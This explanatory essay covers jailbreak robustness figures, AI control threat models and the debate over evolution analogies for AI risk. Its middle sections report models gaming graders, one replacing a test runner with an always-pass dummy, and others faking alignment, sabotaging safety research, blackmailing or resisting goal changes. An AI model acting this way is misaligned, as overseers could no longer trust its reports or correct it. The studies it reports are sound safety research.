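Language models accept a much wider range of inputs than a Go program does. Attackers often want a jailbreak, a way to get a model to help with something it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests of a given type, so an attacker can reuse it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. Experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

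Biological misuse is one of the risks that developers guard against best. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. He also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

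More capable models were not reliably safer. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The UK AI Security Institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much work developers put into defences.

In 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for areas other than biology, but the model and the requests were different.

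*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with a toolkit its researchers built to generate attacks automatically. Finding one that worked in every area they tested cost 58 dollars for Grok 4.5, and finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under 300 dollars. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than 14,000 dollars. These figures apply to an attacker who uses this toolkit without much skill. An expert could probably do better, and the researchers deliberately left some known attacks out of the test.

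Newer models have improved further. In OpenAI's own tests with hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI could not break GPT-5.6 Sol despite its lower refusal rate, so much of that model's protection probably came from separate systems that screen conversations.

An AI assistant that reads a stranger's hidden instructions is closer to the customer in the candy example, because its user has not asked for anything harmful. The security company Gray Swan (2026) began publishing independent measurements of this and other risks on 1 December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that when attackers had up to 15 attempts, their success rates ranged from 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

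Even a 2.3% success rate may be too high. If an attacker made 15 attempts in each of 100 situations, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 90%. A company whose assistant reads thousands of emails a day would need a much lower rate or some way to limit the damage from a single successful attack.

### Cuckoos, hosts and retraining

Many bird species that host cuckoos have evolved to throw out eggs that look unlike their own, and cuckoos have in turn evolved eggs that match more closely. Such a defence usually takes many generations to spread. It may also be narrow, since many hosts that reject a strange egg will still feed a cuckoo chick.

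Developers can respond to new attacks within weeks. KataGo's developer was training against the new attack about a month after Wang and colleagues published it. The UK institute shares the weaknesses it finds with AI companies, and The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the companies try to fix them and tell the institute what they have done. Unlike birds, developers can also look for attacks before anyone uses them. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and then ran new automated attacks against it. The Go experiments suggest that the new attacks are the more informative test, because the defended programs did well against old attackers and badly against new ones.

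Attackers adapt quickly too. Cuckoos and their hosts evolve at roughly similar speeds, whereas someone attacking an AI system can revise a failed attempt in minutes. KataGo had trained against these attacks for about 17 months by May 2024, and the newest attacker still won most of its games. Fast retraining is therefore not enough to put the defender ahead. The outcome depends more on whether a defence also works against untried attacks and on how hard each new attack is to find. The evidence on the second point is somewhat encouraging, because finding new attacks in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

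Defences can also cause mistakes. A host bird that rejects eggs too readily sometimes throws out her own, and a model that screens requests too strictly refuses harmless ones. Defending image classifiers has made them less accurate on ordinary images. One of the best defended classifiers of 2022 was 84% accurate on such images, a level that undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier.

Once people have downloaded copies of an open-weight model, the developer cannot fix those copies, so they stay vulnerable to any attack that works on them.

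### When an attack could lead to a loss of control

Most attacks on deployed models are problems of security and misuse. If a user tricks a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon, the danger comes from what the user wants to do, and the chatbot need not have a harmful goal. The developer can respond as a software company would, by fixing the weakness, watching for abuse and closing accounts.

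The industry has begun to treat jailbreaks this way. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI. The scale resembles one security teams already use for software flaws, and rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker could do anyway, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to find and use.

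Vulnerable systems could still contribute to a loss of human control. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an analysis from FAR.AI, whose researchers also worked on the Go experiments, focuses on helpers, the AI systems that developers use to train, test or monitor a more powerful one. If the powerful system finds inputs that fool a helper, the helper would wrongly report that everything was fine, and people could lose control of the powerful system with no outside attacker involved. The analysis puts less emphasis on vulnerabilities in an AI with good goals, since these do not necessarily make it dangerous, especially if it can repair them.

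How likely a powerful system is to fool the helper depends on its ability and incentive to do so. Training the system to get a high score from the helper, as is done with reward models, creates the incentive directly. Using the helper only to inspect the finished system creates much less incentive. But a developer who has spent a great deal on a model is unlikely to discard it after one failed inspection. If the developer adjusts the training and inspects the model again, each retry is another chance to produce an unsafe model that passes because the helper misses the problem.

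The UK institute notes that a more capable model may be easier to attack if the weaker model monitoring it cannot understand the whole conversation.

The analysis also covers a future in which nobody ever finds an adequate defence. A hostile government might then trick a well-meaning AI into acting against the people it serves. That would mostly be a security failure, since other humans would control the AI. But if the attacker were an AI that had already escaped human control, each system it exploited could give it more influence.

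In 2023, FAR.AI's researchers gave this future a subjective probability of 35%. They put the chance that someone would solve the problem before AI became powerful enough to transform society at 20%, and the chance that the solution would come afterwards at 45%. By "solved" they meant only that attackers could not cause a catastrophe in practice. They drew some hope from cryptography, where codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades, but the encryption standard adopted in 2001 has held up. They still preferred to work on alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable helper systems, because years of research on making AI robust had brought only modest progress.

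## Agents that search for what best satisfies their own goals

In self-directed search, an agent looks for what best satisfies its own goals, rather than an outsider or a training process doing the searching. For example, a home cook making dessert only for themselves might add a little more butter and sugar each week and keep whichever version tastes best. The cook is refining food to suit human taste, much as a snack company does, and after a year the dessert may be as far from ancestral food as any candy bar.

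The dessert is an exploitation failure by the counterfactual test, because it would not exist without the cook's experiments. But it is odd to call the cook a victim, since the cook wanted something delicious and got it. The dessert is a failure only by the standard of genetic fitness, or perhaps of the cook's own health if the habit lasts.

### Why a capable AI might do this

An agent that plans thinks of several options, predicts where each leads, and chooses the one it rates highest according to its own motivations. If the ratings contain errors, the agent is likely to choose an option it overrates. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the agent considers more options. Suppose all the options are equally good, and each rating is off by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-rated of three options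 is overrated by 0.85, the highest of 1,000 by 3.2, and the highest of a million by 4.9.

In this example the agent is only disappointed, since any other option would have been just as good. Harm comes when something bad about an option raises its rating instead of lowering it, as when a plan works by corrupting whoever judges it. A system that can compose millions of elaborate plans might come across such a plan, while a person choosing between three ways to spend a month rarely will.

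If capable agents do search like this, the argument for AI risk can combine novelty and exploitation. New abilities give the agent options that were absent from training, as in Soares's account, and the agent then picks the ones that trigger its motivations most strongly. A new situation alone may do little damage, as when the CoinRun agent ran to the wrong place. Exploitation does more damage, but when it happens in training the developer can stop training, and otherwise it requires an attacker. An agent that searches for what best satisfies its own goals needs no attacker, and it keeps searching after its release.

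### Byrnes on shaping motives too much or too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes considers how an agent acquires its desires. He imagines a future "brain-like" AI with two learning processes, one that updates its beliefs and one that updates its desires. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's beliefs but not what they want. The process that updates desires uses a built-in reward function, which in humans covers such things as pain, food and company. A person who enjoys a new activity, for example, will want to do it again.

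The longer the second process runs, the more closely the AI's desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. If human approval counts towards the reward, a capable AI may come to want approval by any means. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that kidnaps people's families to force them to rate it well. Stopping the process early avoids some of this, but what the AI wants will then depend partly on accidents, such as which experiences it had first. More seriously, people would want it to care about fuzzy concepts such as "human flourishing", and new technology will create cases in which the usual signs of flourishing conflict. Humans can judge such cases by consulting the feelings that the concept grew out of, but an AI without those feelings might extend the concept in a way that people find appalling.

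Byrnes distinguishes goal misgeneralization, where motives go wrong because nothing updated them, from specification gaming (meeting a goal's letter in an unintended way), where the updates themselves make things worse. This is close to the split between novelty and exploitation, with the added point that fixing one failure can worsen the other. For example, the CoinRun agent needed more training, on levels where the coin had moved, while a policy that has over-optimized against its reward model needed less training.

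Byrnes doubts that stopping the updates at the right moment would be enough, because he expects an AI to learn some quirks of the reward function before the intended goal. For example, it would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people show annoyance only when they notice. He is more interested in pausing the updates selectively, and thinks human compassion may already work this way. People learn compassion from others in person, and they don't usually unlearn it when they could harm someone far away without being seen, perhaps because the brain updates these motives only when another person is present.

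One of Byrnes's readers thought the fear of getting caught explained more of people's good behaviour than compassion did. Byrnes largely agreed, but said his argument requires only that some people stay kind when nobody is watching. Another reader objected that "over" and "under" suggest a safe middle, when an AI could easily have both faults at once. Byrnes offers no solution. He thinks today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they learned so much by imitating people. He expects that influence to weaken as the use of reinforcement learning grows.

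### Turner on agents that care about something

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that an agent which really cares about something has no reason to look for inputs that fool its own judgement. Turner imagines one child who wants to work hard at school and another who wants to do whatever his mother would *rate* as working hard. At first they behave alike. As they grow cleverer, the second child has a reason to study the flaws in his mother's judgement, and might scribble nonsense on a blackboard because he has worked out that she would give it top marks. The first child also uses his judgement to compare plans, but a plan that merely fooled his judgement would get no work done, so he doesn't look for one. Turner concludes that developers should not build an AI whose goal is a high score from some evaluator, however good the evaluator is.

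A related argument is about which of these children training tends to produce. Common reinforcement learning methods strengthen whatever processes in the network led up to the reward. Suppose that people press a button to reward a robot when it puts trash in a bin. The robot was attending to the trash at the time, so the reward strengthens that attention. If the robot later discovers how the button works, it has little reason to press it, because doing so would train it to care about buttons and it would collect less trash.

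Turner accepts that the hard-working child can be fooled. The child might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration. Drives within one mind can also mislead each other, as when somebody who wants a gold laptop dwells on how buying it would help the economy. Turner claims that such an agent makes these mistakes without seeking them out.

In 2022, Turner thought it unlikely that an agent would think about reward early enough for training to strengthen those thoughts. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce an AI that reliably prefers raising its reward signal to finishing its task, and tampers with the signal to do so. A critic also objected that a simple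 training method can produce a network that does its own planning, and that this planning may be aimed at reward.

The two positions overlap more than they seem to. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he thinks an AI could likewise avoid experiences that would change what it wants. He would add that training may alter an AI's desires before it can protect them, and that it may protect desires its developers would like to correct.

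### A substitute for a child

Suppose someone offers to replace a father's daughter with a machine that looks and sounds exactly like her, but sleeps through the night and is always pleased to see him. Almost any father would refuse, and Turner's argument explains why. The father judges the offer by what he cares about now, which is his daughter, and accepting would mean losing her. The machine might trigger his parental feelings more strongly than she does, but that gives him no reason to accept. Neither would the addition of a drug that made him forget the exchange.

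Suppose the father has to live with the machine for a year while his daughter is abroad. Every smile is rewarding, and Byrnes's second learning process adjusts the father's desires a little each time. By the end of the year, he may be reluctant to send the machine back. A father who expected this might refuse to have it in the house, just as Byrnes refuses cigarettes. An AI in training usually can't choose its experiences in this way.

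A childless man who enjoys being needed might buy the same machine and be delighted with it. He knows what it is, so he hasn't been fooled, and it gives him the affection and company he wanted. Yet if natural selection were a designer hoping for descendants, the machine would defeat its aim as much as a condom does. One of Turner's critics makes the same point with an AI that values both diamonds and an imitation, "liemonds". If the AI fills the world with liemonds, it makes no mistake according to its own values, but the people who wanted diamonds get nothing they wanted.

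Turner's argument is therefore a good reply to the fear that a capable agent will inevitably deceive itself. It is much less reassuring about an agent whose goals were slightly wrong from the start, because that agent can search hard for what it wants without fooling anyone. Experiments can test how often training produces something like the child who works for the rating.

### Do models pursue the grade?

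A model whose goal is to please its grader and one whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced programming tasks they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in a prompt may recognize the test.

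They applied this to checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later checkpoints also followed the grader's preference more often on trivial matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Højmark and colleagues separately tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after other researchers had trained it to reward hack. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

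This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model towards working for the rating. It doesn't refute Turner's prediction, since breaking a promise is different from interfering with a reward signal. The method also doesn't show whether a model wants the rating for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals.

### From cheating in training to other misbehaviour

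In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat in training will also misbehave in unrelated situations. They used invented documents or hints in the prompt to tell a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the program before any test could fail. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training where those cheats worked. The models that learned to cheat also faked good behaviour, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

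Anthropic reduced this wider misbehaviour in three ways: preventing the cheating, adding safety training on varied subjects, and using *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny (2026) say in *Shallow Beliefs* that inoculation prompting was the most reliable, plausibly because a model with permission to cheat does not learn to be the kind of model that breaks rules.

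Anthropic's training tasks and models are private, so other researchers have tried to reproduce the result with open ones, and they disagree about how general it is. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four models on programming problems with three loopholes. In most runs, the models learned to cheat. In the runs with detailed scores, average misalignment across the tests ranged from about 2% to 15%. The worst model averaged 14.8%, but misbehaved 71% of the time in a test where it could frame a human colleague for misconduct. In two of the four models, training on documents about cheating raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, so the cheating cannot be the whole cause.

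Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Without countermeasures, the runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on the study's misalignment scale. Inoculation prompting lowered the scores to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had measured no benefit from it in their models. Jose and Stastny then tried to give the permission earlier, by training the model on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55, which was more misaligned than the runs without countermeasures.

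Some warning may come before the wider misbehaviour appears. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracks how far a model has internalized a flawed reward on coding tasks. This measure began to rise about 45 training steps before the model's answers to unrelated questions got worse, and it accounted for 77% of the variation in those answers between checkpoints.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wider variety of loopholes and let the models find the cheats unaided. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and in one environment it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models went on to cheat more in some unfamiliar settings, including a chess match against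 a strong engine, but scored roughly zero on Anthropic's tests of wider misbehaviour. Even when the researchers told a model that cheating was evil and then rewarded it for cheating, the rest of its behaviour did not get worse.

Fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour does make these models broadly misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that documents about reward hacking, which they did not use, may teach a model to treat many separate tricks as one bad trait. They also say their training may have been too weak. In a new environment, the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped, even when they could have found a better one. They had learned a set of tricks but had little tendency to search for the best one. A more capable model, or one trained harder, may be more persistent.

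### Cheating that spreads without any training

Agents can also learn a cheat from each other while their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told the agent to report a task it could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test.

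When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not read it. Among agents who could see that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

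Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from copying it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated. Vaid offers two compatible explanations. Agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and they learn a working method from any cheat, accepted or not. Warnings from honest agents worked mainly when the system had not already accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

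Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Where honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

The habit of cheating did not spread far beyond its original setting. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, and in the networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Not every model picked up the habit, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The tasks were also all of one kind,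 and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Most of these agents did little searching. One agent found a trick, an automated check approved it, and the others adopted it. A developer who tests agents one at a time would measure how often an agent finds the trick on its own, which was 7% here, and could badly underestimate how often agents in a team will use it.

### What is searching, and whether the agent approves

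The split between novelty and exploitation works well enough in cases like CoinRun, where nothing is searching, and more varied training is the natural remedy there. If something is searching, it helps to ask what is doing the search and whether the agent would approve of the result if it understood how the result came about.

An AI assistant that cares about its user would presumably not approve of having obeyed instructions hidden in a stranger's email. Greater intelligence helps it resist such attacks, because it has its own reasons to avoid being fooled. But the man who bought the machine approves of his own behaviour, and the AI that likes liemonds would too, so greater intelligence only makes them better at getting what they want. Such an AI may also resist a developer's attempt to change its goals, for the same reason that Byrnes avoids cigarettes.

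If a training process is doing the searching, whether an agent approves of the result can depend on whether it is asked before or after training. The father would have been horrified before his year with the machine to think he could prefer it to his daughter, but afterwards he might sincerely defend the preference. A trained model's approval of its own goals is therefore weak evidence that they are the goals its developers intended.

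## Which reading pessimists and optimists need

Much of the recent debate about the evolution argument concerns Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book uses birth control, ice cream and sucralose (an artificial sweetener with almost no calories) to argue that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it becomes powerful. Critics have mostly argued about the same examples, which mix novelty, exploitation and self-directed search in different proportions. We can test what each side's argument depends on by reclassifying its examples. For instance, we can ask whether the book's conclusion would still follow if ice cream were entirely the work of food companies.

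### Ice cream and sucralose

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an observer who knew how selection had shaped humans would have found it very hard to guess that they would come to like ice cream. They argue that developers likewise cannot work out from an AI's training what it will want later, and that the AI is very unlikely to want anything good for people.

Yudkowsky said that no ancestral food combined so much sugar, salt and fat. A reader objected that ice cream is about 20% sugar and 10% fat, while an equal mixture of honey and animal fat is about 41% sugar and 50% fat. Prehistoric people could get both ingredients. Yudkowsky conceded this but thought it helped the argument, because if people prefer ice cream to a richer food that was available all along, their taste must depend on details such as coldness, which have no obvious link to nutrition.

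*I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes* describes a test of whether people prefer that snack to ice cream. In a survey, six tasters gave both an average score of 8.5. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one liked them equally. Six curious volunteers can't settle the question, and Yudkowsky replied that a snack that good ought to have become a commercial success. Others answered that bears are hard to farm, while cream and plant sugar are cheap to produce in bulk.

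In Yudkowsky's reply, the exploiters are food companies, which use sales to find out which products suit human taste. If the evidence for ice cream is that it outsold other products, ice cream is largely an exploitation failure. One reader's theory about the coldness would make exploitation a larger part of the failure. People reject food that tastes too sweet, but cold dulls sweetness, so freezing may get extra sugar past this natural defence.

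Sucralose is harder to classify. It would not be in food if companies had never looked for ways to make products taste sweet, so by the counterfactual test it is an exploitation failure. But many people who choose it know what it is. They want sweetness without calories, much as a couple using a condom want sex without a pregnancy, so their choice is close to self-directed search.

The book's AI version is closer still. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson quotes a passage about an AI that obeys people while it is weak and later invents "its own sucralose version of subservience". Whatever motive once made the AI obey would then be satisfied by something useless to people, which the AI makes for itself rather than getting it from a company.

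The claim that proxies are fragile holds however the examples are classified, since candy, condoms and sucralose all involve a proxy that no longer tracks its target. The sharp left turn argument depends more on the classification, because it requires examples where a drive failed through novelty or through a person's own search.

Readers of Hanson's essay also disagreed about how hard these tastes were to predict. Falk Lieder argued that any creature with limited brainpower needs detectors for things like food, and that these detectors will roughly check only a few features. One should therefore expect new things with the same features to set them off, and developers might predict similar failures in AI. Erich Grunewald replied that this argument works for ice cream but not for poetry, chess or monasticism. Even if Grunewald is right, predicting the general kind of failure would help a developer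 decide what to test.

### Who would play the food company

A pessimist who relies on the junk food example has to say who the exploiter is in the AI case. If it is the training process, the reward model fails, and the developer can stop training. If it is an attacker, the problem is mostly security. Neither fits an AI that abandons its training goals when it becomes powerful very well, so the remaining candidate is the AI itself.

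Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards this answer in the book's online supplement. On a page about why an AI may not pursue its training goal, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. It might end up liking smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, all of which lead to a red barn during training. They ask what it would do if it were smarter or had more control over its own inputs. An AI that likes bright colours and can choose what it sees would no longer need to paint barns.

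They compare this to the way modern diets and entertainment differ from ancestral ones, but few people design their own snacks or films. The comparison works better if the AI is compared to humanity as a whole, because companies and customers are then parts of one agent looking for what it likes. But these parts have conflicting interests, and many customers would rather be less tempted. An AI with one consistent set of goals has no part that gains by tempting another, and Turner's argument suggests it would not look for ways to fool itself. It could still look for whatever best satisfies a slightly wrong goal, which is all the sucralose example requires.

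On the same page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an online poll in which they asked whether people would pay a dollar to have a million children born to willing parents, each child carrying one of the respondent's chromosomes. A child normally gets 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the offer is genetically equivalent to about 43,000 children. (The supplement divides by 46 and gets half as many.) About 49% of more than 1,500 people said no, and at 10,000 dollars only 30% said yes. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, since Yudkowsky's followers are not typical and some may have distrusted the "shady superbeing" who made the offer. It is still a cleaner example of novelty than ice cream, because nobody had tuned an alternative to tempt the respondents.

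Their evidence about present-day AI also mixes the two kinds of failure. Another page of the supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, compares an AI's good behaviour in ordinary use to human reproduction before birth control. It also treats jailbreaks as a sign of strange underlying drives. But a jailbreak is an input that somebody searched for. If developers learned to block jailbreaks, as some began to do in 2026, that evidence would weaken, but the comparison with birth control would be unaffected.

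A better example for their purpose is a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions hours into a conversation, even though it says this is harmful when asked in the abstract. The user is not trying to make it misbehave. Even here, training on users' approval may have taught the chatbot to agree with people, so novelty may not be the whole cause.

### Gillen's narrower argument

Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, thinks critics make the analogy carry too much of the book's case. On Gillen's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use it, together with examples from AI, only to show that training shapes preferences in complicated ways that nobody understands well. This happens even within a single training run. It follows that alignment is not trivial, but the severe pessimism comes from further premises:

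- Some of the complications are hard to spot, and some are hard to fix.
- Some affect an AI's behaviour only after it has done a great deal of thinking and learning.
- Some appear only after the AI has reflected on itself and corrected what it considers faults, or has built new AIs.

The first step works with any human example, so it would not matter if ice cream turned out to be a pure case of exploitation. The later premises are mostly about novelty and self-directed search. An AI that thinks for long enough will have ideas that its training never covered, and one that builds a successor can choose the successor's goals.

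The drawback is that human history offers little support for those premises. People reflect on their drives but have so far had very limited means of changing them, and they have never designed a more capable species to replace themselves. Gillen notes that the book's chapter on the subject gives brief examples of complications that are hard to spot, but does not support the claim that some are hard to fix.

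One critic doubted that many readers would take the book this way, and said the book never carefully addresses what happens when developers examine a partly trained AI and make changes. Gillen answered that readers can work this out for themselves if they accept that bad goals are hard to detect from behaviour and that fixes often fail to carry over to new situations. Experiments on AI can test both claims. Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from blackmailing people are much more direct evidence than anything about human diets. In those attempts, the narrow fix carried over poorly and broader training did better.

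Hanson mainly objects to a simpler version of the argument, in which change alone is the danger. Selection and culture will make our descendants differ from us too. If nobody can predict what changed minds will want, Hanson says, we should also expect our descendants to kill anyone weaker, so the argument proves too much. Some replied that AI may change faster or have more pliable desires, but he thinks culture already makes humans quite pliable. A pessimist can avoid the objection by adding that AI will search much harder than our descendants for what it wants. The argument then depends on self-directed search, not just new circumstances.

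### Pope on ice cream as a learned reward

Quintin Pope, whose 2023 essay rejects evolution as evidence for the sharp left turn, argued in an exchange with readers that liking ice cream is not a misgeneralization. A person eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and becomes more likely to eat it again, which is what reward is supposed to do. Ancestral and modern humans are more like two copies of a system that learned from different data than like one system trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a modern one.

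For an AI to go wrong in the same way, it would have to behave badly during training and be rewarded for it. Developers could see this happening, and the AI would behave the same way after release. The scenarios that worry Pope's opponents usually involve an AI that behaves well in training and badly later, so Pope thinks the ice cream example does not support them.

A commenter in the same thread agreed that an agent doing what it gets rewarded for has learned correctly, but said the fault then lies in the choice of reward. Developers often choose rewards because they are simple, so they may directly train an AI to do things they do not want. The commenter also questioned Pope's comparison. A language model's long training may be more like evolutionary history, with a single conversation as its lifetime, in which case the model does meet new surroundings after training.

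Pope's argument removes ice cream as evidence of novelty failure, but it leaves a problem much like over-optimization, with the brain's reward circuitry as the reward model. The flattery that OpenAI trained into GPT-4o fits this description, and the company's release checks did not stop it. Developers may therefore miss this kind of failure even when it is observable.

Birth control is a harder case for Pope than ice cream. Someone who has never used a condom can decide to buy one because they understand what it does, and no earlier reward taught them to use it. Pope could answer that sex was rewarding all along, so their motives are what one would expect from their experience. But if so, a system can keep the motives it learned and act on them to bring about something its training never contained. Pessimists fear the same of AI, whether or not it is called "misgeneralization".

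### What developers and breeders can do

The philosopher William MacAskill criticizes the analogy in a different way, by listing things that AI developers can do and evolution could not. They help against the two kinds of failure to different degrees:

| What developers can do | Against novelty | Against exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for good behaviour outside the training situations | Directly addresses the problem | Helps little unless they also prepare for attacks |
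| Watch the AI in many environments, including ones chosen to make it fail | Separates goals that usually go together | Finds some weaknesses before an attacker does |
| Shape one mind in detail throughout training | Can correct a wrong goal that someone has noticed | Can correct a known weakness, but can also push the AI further into a reward model's errors |
| Inspect the AI's internal workings | May reveal a motive before any situation brings it out | May reveal that the AI is working for the grade |
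| Train against a desire to replicate or gain power | Limits the harm if another goal is wrong | Limits what an attacker can turn the AI towards |

Gillen objects that the list is about the whole process of developing AI, whereas the book's analogy is about what one training run produces. The list also does not address problems that appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built successors. But because the list covers both novelty and exploitation, reclassifying the human examples hardly changes MacAskill's case.

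His conclusion is also moderate enough that some failures would not refute it. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extreme (for example, 1% to 40%) and says that his own estimates are lower than those of several colleagues. He favours many measures at once, including ways to slow AI development, but rejects the confidence that only a global halt could make much difference.

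Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks animal breeding is a better analogy than natural selection because breeders deliberately choose which traits to favour. He thinks breeding humans to be friendly and open to correction would probably work across the present range of human abilities, and that if the breeders were careful, it might fail only far beyond that range.

Dogs are the usual example. Most breeds rarely attack people unprompted, even though many dogs now live in cities quite unlike the places where wolves first became companions. This is some evidence against the idea that novelty alone will undo good behaviour. But dogs have never gained the power to do without their owners. One defender of the original analogy points out that humans did gain power during their history, and can now change their surroundings far more than they once could.

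The breeding analogy is much less reassuring about exploitation, because breeding is itself a search. A character in Zack Davis's 2024 dialogue *The Standard Analogy* mentions that when people selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. The breeders used a hen's own egg count as a proxy for the coop's productivity, and bullying raised the first without raising the second. Likewise, selecting insects for small populations led them to eat larvae instead of having fewer young.

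Breeding can also go wrong in traits that nobody measures. Bulldogs and pugs have the looks breeders wanted, but they also have trouble breathing. A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, makes a similar point about tigers. Their orange coats are conspicuous to humans, but their prey distinguish orange from green poorly, so the prey's eyesight created no selection against the colour. Training may similarly let an AI vary in any respect its developers do not test.

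Optimists can reply that training offers more control than breeding. Joe Carlsmith observes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AI models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human text early in training, whereas our ancestors had no concept of fitness for natural selection to attach a motive to. An AI that wanted to be honest, and not just to do things that usually accompany honesty, would be less likely to stop being honest when its options changed. But an attacker might still find an input that made it misapply its concept of honesty.

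All these replies assume that people stay in charge. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, quoted by a reader in a comment on Hanson's essay, defines domestication as control over reproduction. By this standard AI is still domesticated, because humans decide which models to develop and release, but an AI that could copy itself and train its own successors would be feral.

### Can anyone test the pessimists' theory?

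In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about present-day AI. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training did not cover, often giving it new tools, and rarely catch it plotting to kill anyone. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose critics accuse it of helping to destroy the world.

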